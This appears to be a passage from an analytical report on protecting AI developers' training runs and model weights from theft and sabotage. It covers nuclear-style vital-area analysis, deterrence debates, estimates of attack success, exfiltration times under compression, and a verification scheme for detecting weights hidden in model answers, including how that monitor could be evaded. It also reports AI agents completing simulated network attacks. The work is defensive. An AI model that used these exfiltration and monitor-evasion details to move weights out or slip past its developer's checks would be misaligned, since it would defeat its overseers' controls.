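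For nuclear facilities, the IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024) distinguishes attackers who enter a site from those who strike from outside it with drones, missiles or aircraft. It warns that detection, delay and guards may do little against outside strikes, so the operator has to rely more on engineering, and the government may have to take over part of the defence. If P_E, the probability that the protection defeats the attacker, is close to zero, the conditional risk is close to the full consequence. The developer can then reduce its risk only by making a successful attack less damaging.

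### Vital areas and target sets

To decide what to protect against intruders, nuclear analysts identify target sets, the smallest combinations of equipment whose loss would cause a radioactive release. They then choose vital areas, the places an operator must protect so that no attacker can disable a complete target set. The IAEA developed this method for radioactive releases but says it may also apply to facilities with other "high value assets".

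The government first defines how much harm is unacceptable. Analysts then ask whether sabotage of the site could cause that much harm, assuming that it succeeds and ignoring every protective measure. If it could not, they stop. Otherwise they list the events that could lead to the harm. They start with the site's accident studies and add events that safety engineers left out as too improbable, since an attacker can cause several unlikely failures on purpose. They then draw up a logic model of which failures together produce the harm, and replace each failure with the places where an attacker could cause it. The model gives them every target set, meaning each combination of places from which an attacker could cause the harm. Finally, they find the fewest areas that include at least one place from each target set.

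Analysts assess attackers' capabilities only towards the end, so the earlier work remains valid if the threat changes. This is a considerable advantage for an AI developer that knows little about its attackers. None of the steps requires an estimate of how often attacks occur.

The IAEA tells analysts to assume that power from outside the site is unavailable, because attackers can cut it in many ways without approaching the site. A shut-down reactor needs only enough power for cooling and control, but a training run needs the site's full supply. A developer that adopted the same assumption would have to accept that the run may stop, and define the harm as some other outcome that it can prevent.

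A hypothetical site has one set of power equipment, one central network, and two cooling plants, either of which can cool the whole site. Suppose its operator chose to prevent any attack that would keep the site out of action for more than 30 days after outside power returned.

| Target set | Why its loss causes the harm | Minimum to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | Nothing runs without it, and replacement takes months | The power equipment |
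| Central network | The chips cannot work together without it | The central network |
| Both cooling plants | Either plant is enough, so the attacker has to disable both | One of the two plants |

The developer must protect the power equipment, the network and one cooling plant, and can choose whichever plant is cheaper to protect. If it installed a second set of power equipment in another building, an attacker would have to disable both sets, so the developer would need to protect only one. The IAEA recommends doing this analysis while designing a site, because separating duplicate equipment is cheaper then. It also advises keeping less important equipment outside the vital areas, so that fewer people need access to those areas.

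The method needs adapting for checkpoints. If a developer keeps copies in three buildings, an intruder has to destroy all three, so protecting one building should be enough. But if one administrator's account can delete all the copies, that account is a target set on its own. A search for vulnerable places would miss it, and the IAEA guide covers cyberattacks only where they support a physical attack. *Using Vital Area Identification Insights In Security Effectiveness Evaluation* notes that the nuclear method's focus on areas also obscures the specific equipment inside them, and presents a way to recover the equipment combinations from the same logic model. An AI developer would also have to include accounts and software.

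*A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, by Cohn, Sandt and colleagues, objects, as Yadav and colleagues do, that analysts ignore what happens after attackers reach their target. This omission is serious for a training site, because most of the loss depends on what the developer does next.

### Recovery as risk reduction

Backups, spare capacity and clean checkpoints can reduce the conditional risk as much as a far stronger defence would, even though they do not stop an attack.

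Suppose an attack on day 60 of the $5-million-a-day run has a 50% chance of destroying everything the developer has stored on its network. If the developer had no other copy, it would have to repeat 60 days of computing for $300 million, so the conditional risk is $150 million. Now suppose the developer also saves a checkpoint each week to storage disconnected from the network, and needs three days to restart. An accident would destroy half a week's work on average, but a saboteur may be able to strike just before the next save, so the analyst should count all seven days. Adding the restart brings the loss to ten days, or $50 million, and the conditional risk falls to $25 million. To reduce the risk as much by stopping attacks, the developer would have to raise P_E from 0.5 to about 0.92.

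For concealed corruption, the age of the oldest checkpoint matters more than the age of the newest. In the earlier example, the developer kept only the last ten days of checkpoints and had to restart the run at a cost of $300 million. If it had kept one from every week, it could have gone back to day 35 and repeated 25 days for $125 million. Storing old checkpoints costs little compared with producing them, though each is another copy that a thief could steal.

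The developer also has to know that a checkpoint is clean. It can record a digital fingerprint of each file when saving it, then check later that the file hasn't changed. But if the model was already corrupted when it was saved, the fingerprint will still match. To detect poisoned data or tampering during training, the developer has to examine the data, the training software and the model's behaviour, though behavioural tests can't cover every input that might trigger the sabotage.

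Spare capacity is much more expensive than spare checkpoints. Suppose an attack closes a site for 90 days, and the developer has a reserve site half as large. Moving the run there means it loses 45 compute-days instead of 90, which saves $225 million at $5 million a day. If the reserve stood idle the rest of the time, it might cost about $900 million a year, and would pay for itself only if successful attacks came about four times a year. A reserve that normally serves customers makes more sense, because the developer gives up that revenue only in an emergency. A developer or government that cares more about three months of delay than about the price of computing could reach a very different conclusion.

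The IAEA does not allow analysts to count on repairs or mobile equipment until someone has confirmed that the repair is complete or the equipment is running, and it requires them to consider whether attackers might still be on the site. A developer that has never restored a full training run from its offline checkpoints should be just as cautious about assuming it can do so in three days.

### Why a state might prefer sabotage

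Thiergart argues that a state with a comparable model gains more from delay than from theft. The same is true of a state without the computing power to run a stolen model widely. A state that fears falling behind for good might therefore choose sabotage even if it could steal the weights, and it would judge success by months of delay rather than by the developer's costs.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence on this basis, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It argues that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent threat to their survival, and that with the right stabilising measures these threats could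 deter all of them from attempting such a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the regime would also require states to limit domestic AI development.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI sabotage is not comparable to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, and there is no obvious point at which a rival should act. Sabotage may also fail, because a developer can rebuild a data centre or continue training elsewhere. A state that attacks an American data centre also risks a war, possibly a nuclear one, which its leaders might fear more than an American lead in AI. They add that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and stay competitive that way.

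In a reply published beneath their article, a defender of MAIM proposes drawing a clearer red line at thousands of AI systems carrying out fully automated AI research. The defender estimates that such an effort would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government that misreads its rival might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If it believes a breakthrough could come within days, it also has a reason to strike before it is sure.

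The observability objection seems the hardest to answer, because MAIM requires governments to judge another country's secret research correctly and quickly. The Gulf attacks weaken another objection. Wildeford and Delaney had written that people regard missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable, and Iran has since attacked some. But it did so in a war that had already begun, so the attacks give little evidence of whether a state would start a war over a training run.

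Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable, but that is no reason to expect less sabotage. A state can attack a training run without any agreed red lines, and mistaken fears about a rival would make attacks more likely. For a developer, the more practical disagreement is about whether to make its sites harder to sabotage. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney argues that states should keep AI projects mutually vulnerable, since deterrence depends on it. Researchers at RAND favour the opposite approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should deter conflict partly by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

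*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence under MAIM would depend solely on the threat of ballistic missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a stronger argument against relying on MAIM than against protecting training runs, since an unprotected run is also exposed to criminals, insiders and states that have no interest in deterrence. The warning applies less to faster recovery than to stronger barriers, because if a developer could resume a run elsewhere within six weeks, a rival six months behind would gain very little by destroying the site, whether with malware or missiles.

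## Estimating whether an attack would succeed

Conditional risk depends as much on the chance of success as on the loss. The worked example of a weight theft used assumed figures for three alarms and a response team. A real developer has to estimate these figures, and can draw on expert judgement, physical limits such as network speed, and tests of its own defences.

### Stages of an attack

An attack path is one sequence of steps by which an attacker could reach a goal. A thief who wants model weights might have to obtain a login, reach the storage, read the files and move them out. The thief must complete every stage, so

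P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × ...

The formula is exact if each factor is the probability that a thief who has completed all the earlier stages will complete the next one. Analysts make errors when they estimate each stage for an average attacker and multiply the results as if the stages were independent.

Suppose a thief has obtained a login at an AI developer. In 80% of cases it belongs to an ordinary employee, and in 20% to an administrator. Three controls still protect the weights. A thief with an ordinary account gets past each of them 10% of the time. An administrator can change the settings of all three, so a thief with an administrator's account gets past each one 90% of the time. Averaged over both kinds of account, a thief gets past each control 26% of the time.

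| Control | Chance of getting past it, averaged over all thieves | Chance for a thief who got past the earlier controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules on the storage | 26% | 26% |
| Monitoring of bulk reading | 26% | 65% |
| Check on outgoing transfers | 26% | 86% |
| All three | 1.8% | 14.7% |

The true chance that an attack succeeds is eight times the estimate based on averages, because the first two controls stop nearly everyone with an ordinary account. About 95% of the thieves who reach the third control are using an administrator's account.

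The error also distorts decisions about what to buy. If the developer added a fourth control that administrators could switch off too, the product of the averages would fall by three quarters, but the true chance of a successful attack would fall by only a tenth, to 13%. The developer would do better to require a second person's approval before anyone changes one of the existing controls. If that cut an administrator's chance of getting past that control from 90% to 30%, the true chance would fall by two thirds, to 4.9%.

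A dishonest administrator does not need to steal a login and, in this example, would succeed 73% of the time. The developer should therefore calculate an insider's chance of success separately instead of averaging it with the outsiders'.

When an attacker can choose between several paths, assuming the paths are independent overstates the chance of success if they share a weakness. An attacker who can try three independent paths, each of which works 10% of the time, has a 27% chance that at least one works. If all three depend on the same flaw in the login system, they work or fail together, and the chance is still 10%.

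### RAND's 38 attack vectors

One attack path may use several of the 38 attack vectors (methods of attack) that RAND's experts rated in 2024. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several knew of undisclosed cases.

| Category | Vectors | Example | Experts' views on feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
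| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated | Fairly similar |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | Fairly similar |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in its encryption | Fairly similar |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | Fairly similar |
| AI-specific methods | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine learning software | Agreed that feasibility was very uncertain |
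| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping | Very varied |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | Very varied |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds information | Very varied |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing staff | Very varied |

RAND collected the scores, which run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), in several rounds. After the first round, it asked the experts to correct the draft scores, then held workshops where they could debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are RAND's own judgement of where opinion centred. RAND disregarded claims that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not carry out an attack it was known to have carried out.

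RAND's scores are not probabilities of success, so a 4 does not mean an 80% chance and the scores along a path cannot be multiplied. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic, widely available defences, roughly SL1, so most scores are probably too high for a developer with stronger protection. It also counted a vector as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several stages remain. Finally, the scores include whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given its cost and risk, which P_E, the probability that the protection defeats an attacker, does not.

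The scores are more useful for deciding which attacks to take seriously, because experts then only have to agree on whether an attack is feasible at all, which is much easier than agreeing on a probability. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker attacker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND used the same cut-off to build its security levels, placing defences against a vector at the lowest level whose matching attacker class scored above 1.

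RAND gives several reasons to think the scores may be too low. States probably have methods that outside experts have never heard of. Analysts also often judge an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch, such as $500,000 to find or buy a way into a web browser, but a state that already has the tool pays far less to reuse it. Finally, most of the analysis assumes a foreign government working in secret, and RAND expects developers to find defense much harder in countries whose intelligence services carry out operations at home.

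The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that this could change substantially for some vectors.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

A more formal method comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks on organisations such as banks, hospitals and power companies. None of the models covers the theft of AI weights, but a developer could adapt SaferAI's method.

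Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the probability of success, SaferAI divides an attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. It decided against drawing a detailed tree of attacks on one typical network because the data were too sparse and one network would not have represented the variety of real ones. A single AI developer has less reason to avoid such a tree because it only has to describe its own network.

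SaferAI used a Delphi study for one model, of a ransomware attack on a small company. In a Delphi study, experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten quantities, and SaferAI asked about each at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

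The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the probability that an attacker would complete a stage. This gives some support to methods that leave out attack frequency, although probability estimates have less room to differ because they can't exceed 100%.

SaferAI then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a value for every quantity from an expert's stated range, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is. Suppose an expert puts an attacker's chance of completing each of four stages at 50%, but thinks anything from 30% to 70% is plausible. The chance of completing all four is then about 6%, but could be as low as 0.8% or as high as 24%. If the expert's errors are unrelated, they will usually cancel out to some extent. But an expert who overrates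 defences will be wrong in the same direction at all four stages. SaferAI therefore took all the values in each draw from one expert, so that no draw mixed estimates from cautious and confident experts.

Its treatment of linked stages is less careful. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the probability of completing each stage given only the one before it, and argue that this is enough because an attack needs every stage. The argument holds if completing a stage means the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. If experts take the question literally and think only about the previous control, they will underestimate the danger from a stolen administrator's account, arriving at 11% instead of 14.7% in the three-control example.

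Human experts worked on only one of the nine models. For the other eight, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity experts. On the model that both groups estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the model closest to weight theft, espionage by OC5 attackers, access to current AI unexpectedly reduced the risk, because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to Claude's prediction that the tools would hinder such attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline. They advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

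An AI developer adapting the method could drop the number of attackers and attempts, keep the stages, and use the resulting probability of success to calculate conditional risk. It should also ask the experts directly for the overall chance of a successful theft. If they agree on every stage but disagree about the total, the stages probably leave out something they consider important.

### How long the weights take to leave

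The last stage of a remote theft is easier to estimate than the others, because part of it is simple arithmetic:

Exfiltration time = file size ÷ permitted outbound rate

| Permitted outbound rate | 2 terabytes | 200 gigabytes, after tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 2 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 20 days |

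A security team that needs two hours to respond can't stop a 27-minute theft, even if the alarm goes off immediately. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day on outgoing data would stretch the same theft to 200 days, so almost any alarm would leave the team enough time to stop it.

The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server were allowed to send out 10 gigabytes a day, the site could send out 100 terabytes a day, and 2 terabytes could leave in 29 minutes.

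Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could compress weights far more than developers normally do, which could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. A developer should therefore not calculate exfiltration time from the size of its own files alone.

Brown and colleagues convert the time a theft takes into a chance of success by assuming that the developer has the same chance, p, of noticing the theft each day. The thief's chance of finishing undetected is then (1 − p)^T, where T is that time in days.

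| Daily chance of detection | Thief succeeds in a 200-day theft | Thief succeeds in a 20-day theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 98% |
| 1% | 13% | 82% |
| 5% | Less than 0.01% | 36% |

At a 1% daily chance of detection, tenfold compression raises the thief's chance of success from 13% to 82%. At 0.1%, the thief will probably succeed either way, so a strict limit helps little without good monitoring.

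The formula assumes that the chance of catching the thief each day is independent of the other days, which is the same mistake as assuming that the stages are independent. Monitoring that cannot recognise a method on the first day will probably not recognise it on the 200th. If there is a 20% chance that the monitoring cannot detect the theft at all, the thief succeeds at least 20% of the time, however slow the transfer. Changing the monitoring during those 200 days would help more than running the same checks every day.

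Outbound limits also don't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a drive. Brown and colleagues exclude such insiders from their model.

### Checking the model's answers

A developer that sells access to its model cannot set the limit on outgoing data very low, because customers' answers have to leave the data centre. According to *Verifying LLM Inference*, this traffic is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. At 500 gigabytes a day, an attacker who could use all of that traffic would need four days to send out 2 terabytes of weights.

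*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to detect weights hidden in a model's answers. The developer records every request and answer, along with the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample of the requests with the same model and seed. It should produce nearly the same answers, so hidden data would show up as words the model would not have chosen.

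The match is not perfect, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently without any tampering. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in those tokens, which leaves very little room. Checking answers takes less computing time than producing them, because the trusted server can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token.

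The tests covered four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an undetected attacker could send out less than 0.5% as much information as before, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. A theft that would have taken four days would take more than two years, or 80 days if the thief first compressed the weights tenfold.

The researchers calculated this figure without staging a theft. They ran ordinary chat requests and worked out the most information an attacker could hide in tokens the checker would accept. They expect real attackers to hide less, but say an attacker might find requests that give the model more legitimate choices of token, which would make the theft faster. They did not test any frontier-size models.

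The method also depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The attacker has not compromised the checking server or the logs.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which answers the server will check.
- Every outgoing message answers a recorded request.
- The weights have no other way out.

A thief with an administrator's account might be able to make any of the first three assumptions false, so the developer should not treat the check as independent of its other controls. The last assumption is also strong. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes attacks through the hardware and shared networks of rented data centres, which checks on the model's answers would not detect.

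The paper also gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The checker checks individual tokens, so for every million legitimate tokens it would flag up to 10,000 at the higher rate and up to 100 at the lower. A security team could plausibly investigate 100 flags per million tokens, but not 10,000.

### What tests can prove

In a penetration test, a developer hires specialists to break into its systems. If they succeed, they have proved that at least one path works, and the developer can close it. A failed attempt proves much less, because the testers have weeks instead of years, and their contract probably forbids them to bribe or threaten staff. It is some evidence that attackers of similar skill would fail, but very little evidence that an OC5 attack would.

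Even if real attackers resemble the testers, a few failed test attacks are weak evidence that a real attack would fail. If an attack succeeds with probability q, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tests is (1 − q)^n. After five tests with no success, q could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that q is below 5%, a developer would need 59 tests with no success. Few developers could run that many full tests, and tests by the same firm on the same network are not independent.

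Tests of a single stage are cheaper and tell a developer more. The developer can give testers an administrator's account and ask them to move a dummy file the size of the weights out of the building. This measures how well the later controls work once the earlier ones have failed, which the path formula requires and experts find hard to imagine. The developer can also repeat the transfer dozens of times. If the alarm goes off in all of 59 varied attempts, the developer can be reasonably confident that it detects at least 95% of transfers of that kind.

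The developer can measure its response time by running exercises with the security team. The worked example assumed two hours. If the team takes six hours in a surprise exercise on a Sunday night, the developer should recalculate the critical detection point, because alarms it had counted on may come too late. An exercise announced in advance will probably underestimate the response time.

Every test result also has a date. Staff change the network, and attackers acquire better tools.

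### When AI adds to an attacker's skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. One of its measures is the length of the tasks they can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, describes how quickly its estimates became outdated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a new, faster trend.

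AISI also runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

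Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps helps explain such a sudden change. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each one 90% of the time would finish the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it would finish 60% of the time. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but a modest improvement at every step can still turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. An expert who had watched models fail long attacks for years could easily have missed how close they were to succeeding.

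The results do not give the chance of a successful theft from an AI developer. The ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they cover only the later stages of an attack, and a frontier developer's defences may be much better than those on the range. Six completions in ten attempts are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from a different lab, reported similar progress. On its ranges, frontier AI systems exploited real web vulnerabilities, moved through networks resembling a company's, and altered their malicious code to get past defences.

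An AI attacker can also repeat an attempt with little extra effort. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. RAND's scores apply to a single operation, which made more sense when every operation took weeks of human work. Repetition helps the attacker less if a failed attempt sets off an alarm, so detecting failed attempts early becomes more valuable.

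Some of RAND's scores will probably become outdated faster than others. A small group may lack only the skill to find unknown software flaws, and AI can increasingly supply it. AI is of little help to the same group in carrying out an armed break-in or placing a loyal employee inside the company. For attacks that rely on unknown software flaws, a developer should probably score today's OC2 attackers at least as high as RAND scored OC3 in 2024, unless its own tests suggest otherwise. Skill matters less against a limit on outbound data. At 10 gigabytes a day, 2 terabytes takes 200 days for a novice or a state to copy out, unless the attacker can compress the file, get around the limit or switch it off.

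Frontier developers have the advantage of using a new model before anyone outside. Before release, a developer can test its own network with the model, preferably using a version with the refusals removed, as they would be in a thief's copy. It can then revise its estimates for each stage of an attack before attackers have the same help. An annual review would be too slow. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, attackers will have AI that can complete tasks almost six times as long after a year.

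## Ranking attacks by difficulty instead of likelihood

A developer that cannot say how likely an attack is to succeed can often still describe what the attacker would need. Copying the weights over the network might take a few skilled people and some malware, while blowing up a guarded substation would take explosives and a team willing to risk prison or death. Analysts at Sandia developed a method called Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES), which rates each attack by its consequence and its scenario difficulty, meaning how capable an attacker must be to succeed. Attacks that are easy and very harmful take priority.

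In *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, Durán, Wyss and colleagues start from the usual definition of risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, and replace the probability with difficulty. Difficulty depends on the target and the attack, not on any particular group of attackers. If a new hostile group forms tomorrow, an attack may become much more likely, but the weights will be no easier to steal, so the difficulty rating stays the same.

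Wyss also argues that difficulty changes more slowly and predictably than likelihood. That is plausible for a nuclear site with thick walls and armed guards, but less true of hacking, where AI is improving so quickly that difficulty ratings will soon go out of date.

### Why P_E is a poor guide to spending

Sandia's analysts wanted a new measure partly because investment affects P_E, a defence's chance of defeating a specified attacker, very unevenly. Durán and colleagues point out that when the design basis threat is close to a system's breaking point, a small change in the attackers' strength can change P_E greatly. Further from the breaking point, even a large change in their strength hardly affects P_E.

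Suppose a company has several guarded data centres and a design basis threat of six armed attackers. Let n be the number of attackers who come to a site, and b the number its guards would defeat half the time. Purely for illustration, assume that the guards' chance of defeating the attackers is P_E = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(n − b)), which gives an S-shaped curve. Each upgrade raises b by two.

| Site's breaking point (b) | P_E against six attackers | P_E against eight attackers |
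|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% |
| 6 | 50% | 12% |
| 8 | 88% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 88% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 98% |

The upgrade from 4 to 6 adds 38 percentage points to P_E, while the upgrade from 10 to 12 adds less than two. A manager who chooses upgrades by their gain in P_E will spend money at sites near the breaking point and neglect the weakest site, where the first upgrade adds only 10 points. If officials then raise the design basis threat to eight attackers, the site at 8 drops from 88% to 50%, although nothing at the site has changed. An analyst using RIMES would record how strong an attacker has to be to win, and every upgrade in the table raises that strength by the same amount.

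The unevenness in P_E is accurate for the assumed attack. If exactly six attackers came, upgrading the weakest site would achieve little, because they would probably win anyway. P_E misleads managers when they treat the number six, which officials chose, as a fact about the world. An analyst could smooth the curve by averaging P_E over attackers of many strengths, but would then need to estimate how likely each strength is, and Sandia was trying to avoid that kind of estimate.

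RIMES still accounts for the chance of success. Analysts first look for an attack with a reasonable expectation of success, meaning a probability above a threshold they choose, and then rate what the attack requires. The right threshold depends on the attacker. A team that can try only once might want an 80% chance, while someone running AI agents that can retry easily might accept 10%. The same target would be easier to attack at the lower threshold.

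### Thirteen factors and two ways to combine them

*Security Risk Management of Small Modular Reactors* (Cipiti, Wyss and colleagues, 2013) rates each attack from 1 to 5 on thirteen factors. The first seven concern preparation and the other six execution. The table gives abbreviated descriptions of three of the five levels.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | One person | 6 to 12 people | 40 or more, in many teams |
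| Training | Self-taught, no practice | Professional, for critical tasks | Professional in all areas, well rehearsed |
| Support | Minimal | Training facilities, skilled intelligence | Massive, with state backing |
| Tools | On open sale | Typical of insurgents or terrorists | Typical of special forces |
| Number of insiders | None | One | Several acting together |
| Insider access | None | Moderately protected areas | Highly restricted areas, several strict controls |
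| Ingenuity | Straightforward approach | Logical but never used before | Unique, a total surprise |
| Situational understanding | Predictable weaknesses | Infrequent, unpredictable weaknesses | Few and fleeting weaknesses |
| Stealth | Little or none | Hidden for a moderate time | Several hidden operations over a long time |
| Outsiders' commitment | Minimal risk | Deaths possible | Willingness to sacrifice the whole team |
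| Insiders' commitment | None | Modest personal risk | Extreme personal risk |
| Complexity | One simple attack | Several coordinated attacks | Many complex tasks with precise timing |
| Flexibility | One course of action | Some adaptation | Major changes during the attack |

Analysts give each factor the lowest level at which the attack would still work. The list omits the attacker's budget because it matters only through what it buys, such as better tools. Sandia's versions of the list differ slightly. Durán and colleagues count ingenuity as part of execution and leave out flexibility.

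Sandia has used two rules to combine the ratings. One triples the score at each level, so levels 1 to 5 score 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, and the analyst adds up the thirteen scores. Under the other, levels 1 to 5 score 0 to 4, and the analyst squares the thirteen scores, adds them up and takes the square root of the total.

Wyss (2011), in *Risk-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis*, scores a theft of personal data that begins with deceptive emails to the people who maintain a company's cyber defences. Training and stealth get a 3, seven factors get a 2 and four get a 1:

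Sum of scores = (2 × 9) + (7 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 43

Vector length = √(2 × 2² + 7 × 1²) = √15 ≈ 3.9

Wyss gives the 1995 Oklahoma City truck bombing a score of 21. An attack on a temporary high-security site, in which several teams hide close to the guards and attack at the same time, scores 157. That is nearly four times the score for the data theft, but its vector is only twice as long. The score and the vector length rank the three attacks in the same order, but neither reliably measures how much harder one attack is than another.

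### The nuclear facilities

Cipiti and colleagues applied the method to a generic small reactor that Sandia had designed for such studies, using published features of several commercial designs. About six Sandia specialists in reactors, security risk and response forces discussed and rated the attacks. The study's slides give scores for fourteen attacks.

| Consequence | Attacks | Range of scores |
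|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 5 | 15–33 |
| Damage with a small radioactive release | 1 | 25–33 |
| Theft of nuclear material | 1 | 73–109 |
| Core melt | 6 | 57–195 |
| Sabotage of the spent fuel pool | 1 | 117–141 |

Melting the core was generally difficult because attackers had to disable several systems, some of which had backups. One core-melt attack by outsiders was easier than the others, but Cipiti and colleagues found that a simple, inexpensive design change would deal with it. They still concluded that core damage is always possible if a group of outsiders gets into the facility.

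Attacks that only damaged property were much easier. They could shut the plant down and cost the operator a lot of money, but they were not a safety concern, so Cipiti and colleagues let the operator decide whether to prevent them. An AI developer might rank similar attacks much higher, because a long shutdown is one of the main harms a saboteur could do to a training run, even if it endangers nobody.

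Sandia also studied storage sites for used nuclear fuel, which may need protection for decades. Durán and colleagues report that sabotage was moderately to highly difficult and theft very difficult. They had not yet estimated the consequences, so these results could not show which attacks to address first.

The studies are evidence that RIMES can help designers find cheap improvements, but they are weaker evidence that its ratings are accurate. Nobody attacked the generic reactor to test the ratings, and Cipiti and colleagues warn that the results might change considerably for a real design.

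### Four attacks on an AI developer

The ratings below are invented. For simplicity, each attack has one overall difficulty rating and one consequence rating, both from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Difficulty | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights over the network | 2 | 5 |
| Theft of weights by an insider | 3 | 5 |
| Poisoned training data | 2 | 3 |
| Physical strike on the data centre | 4 | 4 |

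The most worrying attacks are easy to carry out and do a lot of harm. Network theft is the first priority because it is easier than insider theft and just as harmful, more harmful than poisoning and just as easy, and both easier and more harmful than a physical strike.

Now the developer improves its network security, raising the difficulty of network theft from 2 to 4. Insider theft, at 3, becomes the easiest attack with the highest consequence, so the difficulty of the easiest theft rises only from 2 to 3. Raising network theft from 3 to 4 was of doubtful value, and raising it to 5 would gain little, because a thief who could use either method would bribe an employee. Durán and colleagues therefore tell analysts to consider the "next easiest" attack before they choose an upgrade. The extra network security would still help against thieves who cannot recruit an insider.

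After the upgrade, poisoning is easier than insider theft but less harmful, so the chart does not determine which to address next. In *Risk-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis for Security Assessment Problems*, Wyss, Hinton and colleagues (2011) leave that choice to the decision-maker's values.

The chart also cannot show whether an upgrade is worth its price. Durán and colleagues say the manager aims to make the easiest attack as difficult as possible within the limits of cost and operations, which assumes the budget is already set. A developer that has to justify the budget still needs something like the break-even attack frequency. It could use RIMES to choose which attacks to examine, then calculate conditional risk for the few upgrades that look most useful.

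### Comparison with RAND's attacker classes

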